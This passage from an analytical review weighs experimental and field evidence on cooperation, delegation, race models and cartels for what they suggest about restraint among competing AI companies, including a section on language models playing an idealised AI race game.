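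The gap in cooperation between groups and individuals is narrower when the experimenter makes the opponent reciprocate than when the opponent always cooperates or is free to choose. Groups seem to exploit an opponent that always cooperates more readily than individuals do. For AI companies, this is a reason to prefer conditional promises, such as a pause that lasts only as long as rivals keep to theirs, over unilateral ones.

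Power also affected how often players competed in Wildschut and Insko's experiment, where some had more influence than their opponents over either the opponent's earnings or their own. The stronger players competed 80 per cent of the time and the weaker ones 65 per cent, compared with 57 per cent where power was equal. Stronger players also cared more about out-earning the other side, but this finding comes from a questionnaire and does not prove that the wish to win made them compete. Experiments with unequal endowments suggested that cooperation works best when the richest players are those whose restraint does the most good. Wildschut and Insko's experiment suggests that such players may be the least willing to hold back, at least when they meet only once.

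### When groups meet again

Most of the evidence on groups comes from games played once or for a few rounds, and repetition changes the results. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (Kagel and McGee, 2016), two-person teams played other teams and individuals played other individuals, in a series of matches with a fixed number of rounds. The teams started out less cooperative than the individuals, as the psychologists would have predicted, but soon became more cooperative. In their discussions, teammates pointed out how much more both sides would earn by cooperating and reasoned that the other team must have noticed it too.

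In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2022) compared teams with individuals in games without a known end. To find out what made teams different, they also paired some decision-makers with a silent partner who had no say. These players behaved much like individuals. The difference therefore seems to come from discussing the decision, since deciding for somebody else changed little by itself. Shareholders who never speak up may likewise influence a chief executive less than a few colleagues who take part in the discussion.

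Noise does not seem to put groups at a disadvantage either. Cason and Mui (2018), in *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies*, studied a repeated game in which chance sometimes reversed a player's intended action. Groups and individuals cooperated at similar rates overall, although groups chose forgiving strategies more often.

These studies weaken the claim that companies are bound to be worse at restraint than individuals, but how much depends on whether companies get the chance to learn. Kagel and McGee's teams did worst in their first match and improved from one match to the next, with a fresh start each time, whereas AI companies are in the equivalent of their first match.

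Talk may make up for the lack of practice. In *Cooperation through communication* (Kagel, 2018), opponents could talk freely, and 95 to 100 per cent of both teams and individuals cooperated in the first round. They talked mainly about the money they could earn together and hardly mentioned punishment. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that communication widens the gap, but Kagel's players, unlike those in a single-round game, had earnings in later rounds to protect.

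Kagel also found that restoring cooperation after an early breach usually required compensating the player who had been cheated. The two-company payoffs show why a cheat might agree to this. After the breach, the cheat has earned 5 and its victim nothing. If the cheat then holds back for one round while the victim races, each has 5 after two rounds, compared with 6 if nobody had cheated, and they can return to earning 3 a round. The cheat gives up the 1 it would have earned in that round if both had raced, but earns 2 more in every later round, so holding back is worthwhile if the continuation probability is at least a third.

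Among five companies, compensation would be more complicated, because a breach would harm the other four to different degrees. That may partly explain why price agreements in the larger laboratory markets almost never recovered. Still, an agreement between AI companies could specify in advance what a violator would owe the others, such as a longer pause than theirs.

### Groups sharing a resource

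The games in this section have so far had two sides. *The tragedy of the commons revisited* (Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans, 2009) reports an experiment on a commons where what players take now affects what is left for later. Each player was either an individual or a group of three. In one part of the experiment, each player managed a resource without rivals, and in another, several players harvested from the same pool. The researchers could therefore distinguish players who overused a resource because they planned badly from those who did so to get ahead of the others.

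Groups planned better than individuals when they had the resource to themselves. When they shared it, they were also more competitive, which outweighed their better planning and made their use of it less efficient. This suggests that a company with a careful board and expert staff may well understand its own risks better than a single impulsive founder would and still race harder.

The group's decision rule also mattered. Gillet and colleagues trace part of the problem to the median voter, whose vote settles a majority decision. She gave up her original preference in the early rounds as the pool shrank. Groups that needed unanimity started out more efficiently than individuals but quickly became more competitive. Giving every director a veto over a faster schedule might therefore slow a company at the start of a race, but this experiment gives little reason to expect the effect to last.

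### Acting through someone else

People may behave worse when somebody else carries out the decision. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which players repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient. Some made the choice themselves, and others hired an agent to make it for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

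People may give less through an agent even if nobody orders the agent to be mean. Suppose a player would feel obliged to give 3 out of 10 if he had to hand over the money himself. If he can choose between an agent who gives 3 and one who gives nothing, he may pick the second and keep the extra 3 without having refused anyone himself. Agents who want work therefore learn to give little. The agent and his employer can then each hold the other responsible for the decision.

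In experiments that let the victims of a harmful decision punish the people behind it, they mostly punished whoever had made the decision, so a person who delegated it was fairly safe from punishment. Investors in an AI company can similarly back the chief executive who promises the fastest progress without ever having to vote to cut a safety test. Within the company, an executive can set a launch date and leave a team to work out which safety checks will fit before it.

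The recipients in these experiments were strangers who could do nothing in return, so the result bears more on how a company treats the public than on how it treats a rival that can retaliate. The players also lost nothing from a bad outcome, whereas investors whose company caused a disaster could lose their investment, though not the larger sums that the disaster would cost everybody else.

### Executives and officials as players

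In the chapter *Laboratory Experiments*, Fréchette (2015) reviewed thirteen studies in which professionals and students played under the same conditions. In most of them, a researcher testing a theory would have reached the same conclusion with either group. This supports using student experiments to test mechanisms, but one group could still be more cooperative than the other in every condition, for example if executives are tougher than students or better at working out where their interests lie.

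Fehr and List (2004) found such a difference in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, which compared chief executives from the Costa Rican coffee industry with students in a trust game like the one in rural Bangladesh. The executives sent and returned more than the students, so they ended up with more of the available money.

In part of the experiment, senders could threaten to fine a partner who returned too little. Partners returned the least when the sender made the threat, more when no fine was available, and the most when the sender could have made the threat but chose not to. Most executives and most students made the threat anyway, although executives did so less often. Similarly, fines in Ostrom's commons experiments worked best when players had agreed to them and rarely used them. For AI companies, this suggests that a pact should include penalties but that members should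 be slow to threaten to use them.

The executives were more trusting in a game where trust created wealth, but experienced negotiators looked less accommodating when dividing a fixed sum. For *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), LeVeck, Hughes, Fowler and colleagues recruited 102 people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, to play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

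A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. The elites were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, and those with more experience tended to demand more. Wildschut and Insko mention studies of the same game in which groups making the proposal claimed a larger share than individuals did. Together, the two findings suggest that negotiations between companies could fail more easily than those between students, because teams might offer less and experienced executives might refuse more. No experiment has tested that combination.

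A safety agreement would require the companies to trust one another to slow down, a kind of problem the executives in Costa Rica handled well. It would also require them to divide the burden, and on division the elites were hard to satisfy. Much may depend on which problem the negotiators take up first. If they start with how long each company must pause, they are starting with how to divide the burden.

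All of these professionals played for themselves, with small sums and no colleagues to consult. The experiments show that executives are, on the whole, not very different from students as people, but they don't test how executives decide in their jobs.

### What a company adds

No experiment has yet combined a legal duty to shareholders, investors who can replace the decision-maker, and staff who can resign or protest. Each could push a company towards restraint or away from it.

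Directors of an ordinary American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Courts seldom overrule a business decision that directors made in good faith, so a board that wanted to delay a model could usually defend the delay as protecting the company from ruin, even though a pause costs money and most of the benefit goes to outsiders. The duty may serve more as an excuse for speed than as a constraint, much as group members justify selfish choices as loyalty. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This makes restraint easier to justify but does not require it.

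Investors who can dismiss a chief executive resemble the colleagues in the accountability experiment and the employers in the delegation experiments, and both suggest that such investors would make a chief executive more competitive. Founders who control the votes are less exposed to this pressure. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta, can ignore investors whether they want him to speed up or slow down. The experiments with unaccountable leaders suggest that he would behave more like an individual, which could make restraint more or less likely.

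Investors who own parts of several rivals have a different interest. In the four-player token game, an investor with equal stakes in two players loses when one of them contributes a token, because the two together get back only 0.8 times its value. With equal stakes in three players, the investor gains, because the three get back 1.2 times its value. Large index funds hold both Alphabet and Meta, and Alphabet owns part of Anthropic. Such investors might welcome a slower race, but they would have to tell the people running the companies, and competition authorities might object to that.

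Staff can also push for or against restraint. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees of AI companies have since written open letters too. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a threat to resign is serious. But a company that pauses may also lose people who want to work on the most advanced models or whose shares depend on rapid growth for their value. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Employees can therefore defeat a board, and a board trying to impose a pause would have to take that into account.

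An experimenter could build these pressures into a laboratory game fairly cheaply. Each company could have one player who decides, three owners who can vote to replace him, and several workers who can take some of the company's tokens and move to another company. The accountability experiment suggests that the experimenter should vary the owners' instructions, telling some to care only about earnings and others that they will also share any harm to outsiders.

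## Models, experiments and role-play exercises framed as an AI race

Most of the games described so far had nothing to do with technology, so applying them to AI companies requires arguing that the companies face a similar situation. A smaller body of work deals directly with the AI race. Most of it consists of mathematical models, and the main experiment with human players took its rules from one of them.

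### One race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

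Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. Winning this way is worth roughly *s* − 0.2 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore lets the leader win only if *es* is at most 0.2. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets *s* at 0.2 divided by *e*. At an enmity of 0.2, it chooses full safety. At 0.5 it chooses 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster, and at 1 the chance is 80 per cent.

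A smaller lead makes the leader less cautious, as greater enmity does. Halving the lead to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5 cuts the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2, and two equally capable teams would take no precautions at all. On this model, the narrow gaps between the leading AI companies in 2026 are dangerous in themselves.

Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the precipice* found that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also rose as teams learned more about each other. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.6. Two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, would each choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both capabilities, the winner's safety averages about 0.33. With five teams, the two figures are 0.2 and 0.17.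 Random draws produce more close races than lopsided ones, and teams that know they are close cut nearly all their precautions.

This is compatible with repeated games, where better monitoring should, in theory, support restraint, because the information is of a different kind. Players in a repeated game need to know what their rivals have done so that they can respond. The teams in this model learn how strong their rivals are, and they choose only once, so they cannot respond. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts draw a similar distinction in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. They think that openness about safety measures is probably good, while openness about source code and capabilities could intensify the race.

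AI companies currently know more about each other's strength than about each other's conduct. If the model is right, the reverse would be safer. The result could also do harm if companies oversimplified it. The EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, warns that teams who learn that ignorance is safer might become secretive, making it harder for them to trust one another.

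All of this depends on the first AI being so powerful that only winning matters. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts also object that the model leaves out how teams adapt to one another over time and how rewards or penalties might change their behavior.

### Promises with penalties attached

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) added both in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two teams race for about 100 rounds to win a prize of 10,000, which is far more than they earn along the way. In each round, a Safe team pays a small cost and advances one step. An Unsafe team avoids the cost and, in the main example, advances 1.5 steps, but if it wins it may lose everything in a disaster. The paper uses evolutionary game theory to study how strategies spread in a population of 100 players, who tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

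Two Unsafe teams reach the prize in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round as two Safe teams, before allowing for disasters. If the risk of disaster is below a third, both teams gain by racing. If the risk is above about 78 per cent, Safe play spreads on its own. Between those levels, the teams would do better if both played Safe, but Unsafe play spreads anyway, so only this middle range is a social dilemma.

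The 78 per cent figure comes from adding up what each strategy earns against one opponent of each type. A Safe team gets half the prize against another Safe team and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe team gets the whole prize against a Safe team and half against another Unsafe one, and it earns both 1.5 times as fast, provided it avoids disaster. Safe play therefore earns more when 0.5 is greater than 1.5 × 1.5 × (1 − risk), which requires a risk above about 78 per cent.

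Penalties for all Unsafe play can solve the dilemma, but severe penalties that burden the punisher little also stop teams from racing when the risk is low and both would gain from it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They propose letting teams decide before the race whether to promise to play Safe. The promise binds only if both teams make it. If a team then breaks its promise, the other team or an outside institution can slow it down. A team that refuses to promise can play Unsafe without a penalty, but it will usually face a rival that plays Unsafe too.

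In the calculations, this freedom led to racing when the risk was low and mostly Safe play when it was higher. In much of the middle range, the most successful teams were those that promised, kept their word and punished cheats. This strategy worked best when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher only a little. In one example, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 steps to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stays ahead. If punishing slowed the punisher by a whole step, the punisher would stop while the cheat kept moving slowly, and some cheats survived under those terms.

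These conclusions depend on someone detecting and punishing cheating, which the experiments with unreliable information give reason to doubt. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts mention penalties such as refusing to share knowledge, damaging a violator's reputation so that it cannot recruit, and even cyber-attacks.

With only two teams, neither can profit by staying outside a pact, because a refusal cancels it. If one of five companies refused, either the pact would no longer bind the other four or they would have to hold back while the fifth raced. Han and colleagues leave commitments among more than two players to future work.

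They also judge whether an outcome is desirable only by the racers' earnings, and assume that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. By that standard, two teams should race when the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. This could be reasonable for a product that might embarrass its maker, but it makes little sense for a system that might kill people who had no part in the race. The warning about over-regulation therefore applies much better to ordinary commercial risks than to catastrophic ones.

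### Why companies might want common rules

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the company down. A catastrophe harms every company, whoever causes it.

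In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies put a larger share of their resources into speed as the number of companies grows, because a company's safety work matters only if that company wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. If the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more companies, AGI therefore arrives faster and is more likely to be catastrophic.

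When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI brings the winner 10 if it is safe, every company loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so all the companies would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that loses the race can expect −8, so each would rather win if the others are going to race anyway.

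This helps to explain why fear of a shared disaster may not hold companies back. In the climate game, a player's contribution could tip the group over its target and save everyone's money. A company that drops out of this race cannot prevent the disaster, because somebody else will probably finish. But it would gain from a rule that slowed everyone, so companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as some have done. Bueno de Mesquita says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that such requests need not come only from public spirit.

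According to the same account, Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita's research also implies that one company can slow its rivals by credibly committing to move more cautiously, because each rival then has less need to hurry. The experiments offer only mixed support for this. Groups tended to exploit an opponent that always cooperated, and the game-show finalists hardly responded to signs that the other finalist would split. The result depends on how companies react to a rival's caution, and the model assumes that they calculate what is best for themselves.

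The effect of limits on computing power depends on the number of companies. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. But below a critical number of companies, extra resources can lower the chance of catastrophe, because companies spend part of them on safety, while above that number extra resources raise it. A cap on spending, which looked helpful in the Purdue contest for power, could therefore make catastrophe more likely when there are few companies. Nobody knows whether five or six frontier developers is above or below the critical number, which depends on the size of the prize and the losses.

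### An experiment with two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the Han model. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and based their main analysis on 338 of them, whose average age was 28. Each participant represented a company and played one race against an anonymous rival. In each round, both chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and how far each had got.

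The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which makes nine rounds on average. The instructions gave the average as ten because of an arithmetic error. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Players also earned a little in every round. Each got 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, a player who had won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback and kept the earnings from each round.

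The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a Safe rival | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 | 12.2 |

Two Safe players each earn 9 along the way and 50 from sharing the prize, for a total of 59 each. Two Unsafe players each earn 18 plus 50, but keep the 68 only if they avoid a setback. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, their expected payoff is 61.2 each, slightly more than two Safe players earn, so there is hardly a dilemma. Restraint becomes better for the pair only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent (1 − 59/68).

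A player who chooses Unsafe in just one of nine rounds against a Safe rival wins the whole prize, because a lead of half a step is enough. The player earns 8 from the Safe rounds, 2.4 from the Unsafe round and 100 from the prize. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, one Unsafe round in nine carries a risk of 6.7 per cent, so the expected total is about 103. The rival ends up with 8.6 instead of 59. Playing Unsafe in every round against the same rival would bring only 48.6, so a player who cheats does best by cheating only once.

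The threat of retaliation doesn't remove this temptation. Suppose that the rival copies the other player's previous move. A player who chooses Unsafe in round five and then returns to Safe has a one-in-five chance that the race ends before the rival can respond. If it continues, the rival draws level in round six and the two share the prize, although the player who cheated still carries a small risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that player can expect about 5 units more than by playing Safe throughout. Cheating is worthwhile even though the rival sees it immediately, because the prize is so large compared with everything else.

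### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict how they played.

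The researchers added the 10 per cent condition after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that condition chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the difference, but the summary statistics are clear.) The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that control for who the players were and what had happened in the race. The three conditions also ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of players at the lowest risk and 23 per cent at the middle one.

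Participants responded little to risk. Mutual racing was worth nine times as much at the lowest risk level as at the highest, but the rate of Unsafe play differed by only 8 percentage points. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to interpret the results. It fitted best when its players had only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often switched strategy at random. When that tendency was stronger, the model predicted Unsafe play almost all the time at the two lower risk levels and almost never at the highest.

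The paper's title refers to results that the researchers looked for only after their predictions had failed. Such exploratory results are more likely to arise by chance, because researchers can choose among many patterns.

The clearer finding is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In one regression, a player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 70 per cent chance after the rival played Unsafe. The estimate was smaller, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, when the researchers allowed for some pairs of players choosing Unsafe more often than others in general. They warn against reading the estimate as the effect of one move on the next, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

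The evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks is weaker than the title suggests. It comes mainly from rounds after both players had chosen Safe, where players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. In the estimates for rounds after a player had chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

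These patterns predict little about an individual's choices. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, trained a program on the same data to predict each choice from the two players' last moves, their positions, the level of risk and the round. The program relied most on the rival's last move, but its balanced accuracy was 54 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that the tendency to answer in kind is familiar from the prisoner's dilemma. In this experiment, it persisted in a game with a large final prize, and it also applied to safe play, since players who saw a Safe move were more likely to play Safe themselves. It is unclear how much the AI setting contributed, because the instructions described a race for "technological supremacy" and never mentioned AI.

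The players could not talk, agree on rules or penalise each other, so the experiment did not test any of the conditions that raised cooperation in Ostrom's groups. It is a reasonable model of two companies racing without communicating. The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, which leaves out the main reason for wanting AI companies to slow down, that a catastrophe could harm everyone else too. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who started Safe and then copied an always-Unsafe rival would end half a step behind with a certain 16.6 units, while two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 each. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a company that falls behind suffers from the winner's catastrophe along with everyone else.

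Researchers could easily add a minute of chat to the experiment, or a setback that also wiped out the rival's earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing transparency, liability and coordinated slowdowns. Until someone runs such tests, their experiment is better evidence about the temptation to race than about what could restrain it.

### Language models as players

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, extended the game to as many as five players. The new players were large language models, and the human data came from the earlier experiment, so no one has yet run this race with human players and more than two companies.

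In two-player races, people chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano did so in 17 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 33 per cent, while three Google models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came close to the human rate, and its pattern of play still differed from people's. Most of the language models kept to a few similar sequences of moves, whereas people played in many different ways.

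Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time as the group grew, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. These results are weak evidence of how the number of companies affects restraint, because adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone plays Safe, each player gains 1 unit a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player race, because five players share the same benefit and each still pays the full cost of safety. In a nine-round race, five Safe players end with 18.2 units each, and five Unsafe players with 27.2 if they escape a setback. With five players, restraint is therefore better for the group only if the maximum risk exceeds about 33 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for two.

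It is also doubtful whether a language model's moves reflect a strategy. Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but the study did not test them.

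Wording also affected the models' moves when the game stayed the same. Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and varied the story of the race. The story affected how often Qwen raced only when P meant Safe. Models were also told that they were playing a cautious or a bold executive, and Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious, depending on the model. The human players' measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with their choices.

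A researcher can therefore get nearly any level of restraint from some of these models by choosing how to describe the situation. A language model has no investors or staff and loses nothing in a setback, so its play is weaker evidence about how executives would behave than the play of students, who at least understand that they are giving up money. Its play might be worth studying for its own sake if companies let such systems make decisions for them. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

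### Patent races and role-play

Economists studied races in the laboratory long before anyone framed them as AI races. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, had people compete for a patent in a multi-stage race where progress depended partly on luck. He was testing Christopher Harris and John Vickers's theory that the leader invests more than the follower and that both try hardest when they are close together. The results gave the theory only limited support.

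In a race like that, catching up costs money whether or not the follower succeeds, so a follower who is far behind has good reason to give up. In the game by Fernández Domingos and Han, a player loses nothing by playing Unsafe unless they win, so the follower has good reason to gamble. Whether a lagging AI company gives up or cuts corners may depend on whether it has to spend money up front or risks a loss only later. It has to pay for computing power in advance, as in the patent race, but it can skip a safety test at no immediate cost, and any harm comes later. A rival's lead could therefore discourage a poor company from buying more chips and also encourage it to test less.

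Role-play exercises allow the bargaining that these games leave out. In one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, participants act as the leaders of governments and AI companies while facilitators manage events. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races kept developing, and players often made international agreements that were then hard to uphold. The facilitators concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete.

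This is weak evidence that coordination works. The facilitators helped decide the consequences of the players' choices and later judged what the games had shown. If they believe that careless development leads to disaster, games with careless players will tend to end that way. No comparison group played without the option of making a treaty, and the 43 games can't be treated as repetitions of one experiment because they ran over four years with different participants.

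The exercise is more useful for identifying what the simpler games omit. Cybersecurity was a recurring theme, and none of the models or experiments above lets a player steal a rival's work. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a theft that halved the leader's advantage would also halve the level of safety it could maintain, unless its lead had been larger than it needed.

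## Field evidence from villages, cartels and self-regulating industries

Role-play exercises and games both place people in invented situations. Evidence from real situations comes from villagers who share a forest or fishery, rival firms that agreed to limit competition, and industries that set up their own safety bodies. The firms resemble AI companies more than the villagers do. But the village studies test whether people's behavior in a game is related to their behavior outside it, which the whole argument assumes.

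### Whether play predicts conduct

In the Bale region of Ethiopia, groups of villagers manage stretches of forest together. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) used a public-goods game to measure conditional cooperation in 49 of these groups. A conditional cooperator contributes more when he expects others to contribute more. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forest more successfully. A survey suggested that this was partly because conditional cooperators enforced cooperation by spending their own time monitoring the forest.

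The cause could run the other way, since living beside a well-kept forest may teach people that cooperation works. In *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, Rustagi accounts for earlier differences between groups and for people not joining them at random. He finds that forests did best where groups had both formal rules on use and cooperative values, and that neither was enough alone. A signed pact among AI companies that all expect one another to cheat would have rules but lack the cooperative values.

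Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, found a similar link among individuals. They studied 114 fishermen at a lake in north-eastern Brazil, most of whom lived mainly from fishing grounds that anyone could use. They measured restraint by the size of the holes in each fisherman's shrimp traps and the mesh of his nets, because finer gear also catches the young. Fishermen who cooperated more in a public-goods game exploited the grounds less, as did those who were more patient in choices about money.

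Torres-Guevara and Schlüter (2016), in *External validity of artefactual field experiments*, did not find as clear a link even in another fishing community. They ran a one-shot public-goods game and two tests of patience in Tasajera, a small community on Colombia's Caribbean coast.

In *Exploring External Validity of Common Pool Resource Experiments*, Gelcich, Guzman and colleagues (2013) had members of Chilean fishers' unions with better and worse records play a commons game. Members of the less successful unions cooperated less, and fishers who belonged to no union did not cooperate at all. The researchers then introduced an individual quota with a penalty too weak to deter a selfish player. Only members of the successful unions kept to the quota until the end of the game. The weak rule therefore helped only people who were already used to showing restraint together, which is discouraging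 for companies that are used to competing.

The cases where cooperation in experiments matches restraint in real life are mostly small communities using a local resource. Neighbours there can often see one another's nets and traps, and few can earn a living elsewhere. Neither condition holds for AI companies, and the link between experimental and real-life behaviour is much weaker in studies outside such communities.

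*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) is the broadest single test. In it, 363 people, mostly current and former London students, played seven games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund. On another day, as participants left the laboratory, a research assistant asked them for help with some boxes, the loan of a phone or a donation. In the 2015 working-paper version, only one of 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

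The test was not very sensitive. Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, so a correlation had to reach at least 0.23 to count as significant. The three requests for money together covered 180 people, which gives a more precise estimate. Across that group, the correlation with contributions in the public-goods game was −0.02, which makes a true correlation much above 0.13 unlikely.

The working paper also lists 14 earlier studies that compared a public-goods game with behaviour elsewhere. Six found a link, six found none and two had mixed results. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that journals favour positive findings, so the true share of studies finding a link may be lower. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the review in the 2019 version covered many kinds of games and found an average correlation of 0.14 between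 behaviour in the games and outside them. If both measures followed a bell curve, someone in the more generous half of players would have about a 54 per cent chance of being in the more generous half outside the game, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez showed that a game can predict behaviour outside the lab better when it more closely resembles the real situation. They started with the dictator game, in which one player divides money with a passive recipient, and gradually made it more like giving to a charity collector. The recipient became someone in real need, the players earned the money first, and they faced the person asking. Each change brought the players' choices closer to what they later gave a collector on campus, but the changes did not help predict whether they would follow a link about volunteering. This evidence suggests that a game modelled closely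 on a decision to delay an AI system might predict such decisions but be little help in predicting whether the same executives would share safety research.

These studies test whether people who cooperate in games also cooperate outside them. A game could fail to identify generous people and still correctly show how a condition such as talking affects cooperation outside the lab, which these studies don't test. So the weak correlations mostly count against expecting companies to hold back because decent people run them.

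A more troubling result comes from a fishing pond in the Netherlands, where cooperation failed to carry over from the laboratory. Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012), in *From the lab to the field*, studied recreational fishermen at a private facility under rules that made each group earn more when its members caught fewer fish. The fishermen did not cooperate at all. Further treatments showed that the cause was the activity, rather than the type of people or the absence of a laboratory. People would not cooperate when it meant fishing less, whether the group's reward was money or more fishing later.

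Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2011), in *Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment*, added punishment and reward, which work so well in public-goods games. Participants directed punishment at non-cooperators, and the more cooperative ones gave rewards, but neither raised cooperation.

In most laboratory games, participants hold back by moving a token from one column to another, which they neither enjoy nor dislike. People who go to a fishing pond, by contrast, want to fish. Similarly, many people join a frontier developer because they want to build the most capable systems, and a pause would require them to stop. If the pond is a fair guide, laboratory games understate how hard restraint would be for them, and fines may not be enough to overcome the added difficulty.

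### Rival firms that agreed to hold back

Cartels are groups of real firms that agree to keep prices up or output down, as players did in the oligopoly experiments. They harm customers and are usually illegal, but they test restraint among competitors under relevant conditions, since a cartel often consists of a few firms that meet repeatedly to discuss their agreement and can cheat on it in secret. Their managers also answer to real shareholders, and the sums are large.

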